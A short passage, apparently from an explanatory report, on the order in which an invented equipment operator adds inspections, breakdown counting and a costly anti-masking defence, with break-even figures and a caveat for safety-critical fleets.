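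The invented operator would begin by inspecting equipment before replacing it, which saves money even without an attack, and by counting breakdowns, which costs almost nothing. It would then add random inspections at a scale its crews can handle. It should consider an expensive system to prevent masking only after these steps, because they reduce what such a system can save. Once counting breakdowns has cut the masking loss to €254,000, the complete €50,000 defence breaks even when the annual probability of a masking attack is about 20%, instead of 5.8%.

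That order applies only to a fleet whose breakdowns are costly but not dangerous. If one missed failure could kill people, the operator should start with the protective devices and regular inspections, because counting breakdowns would mean waiting for an accident.
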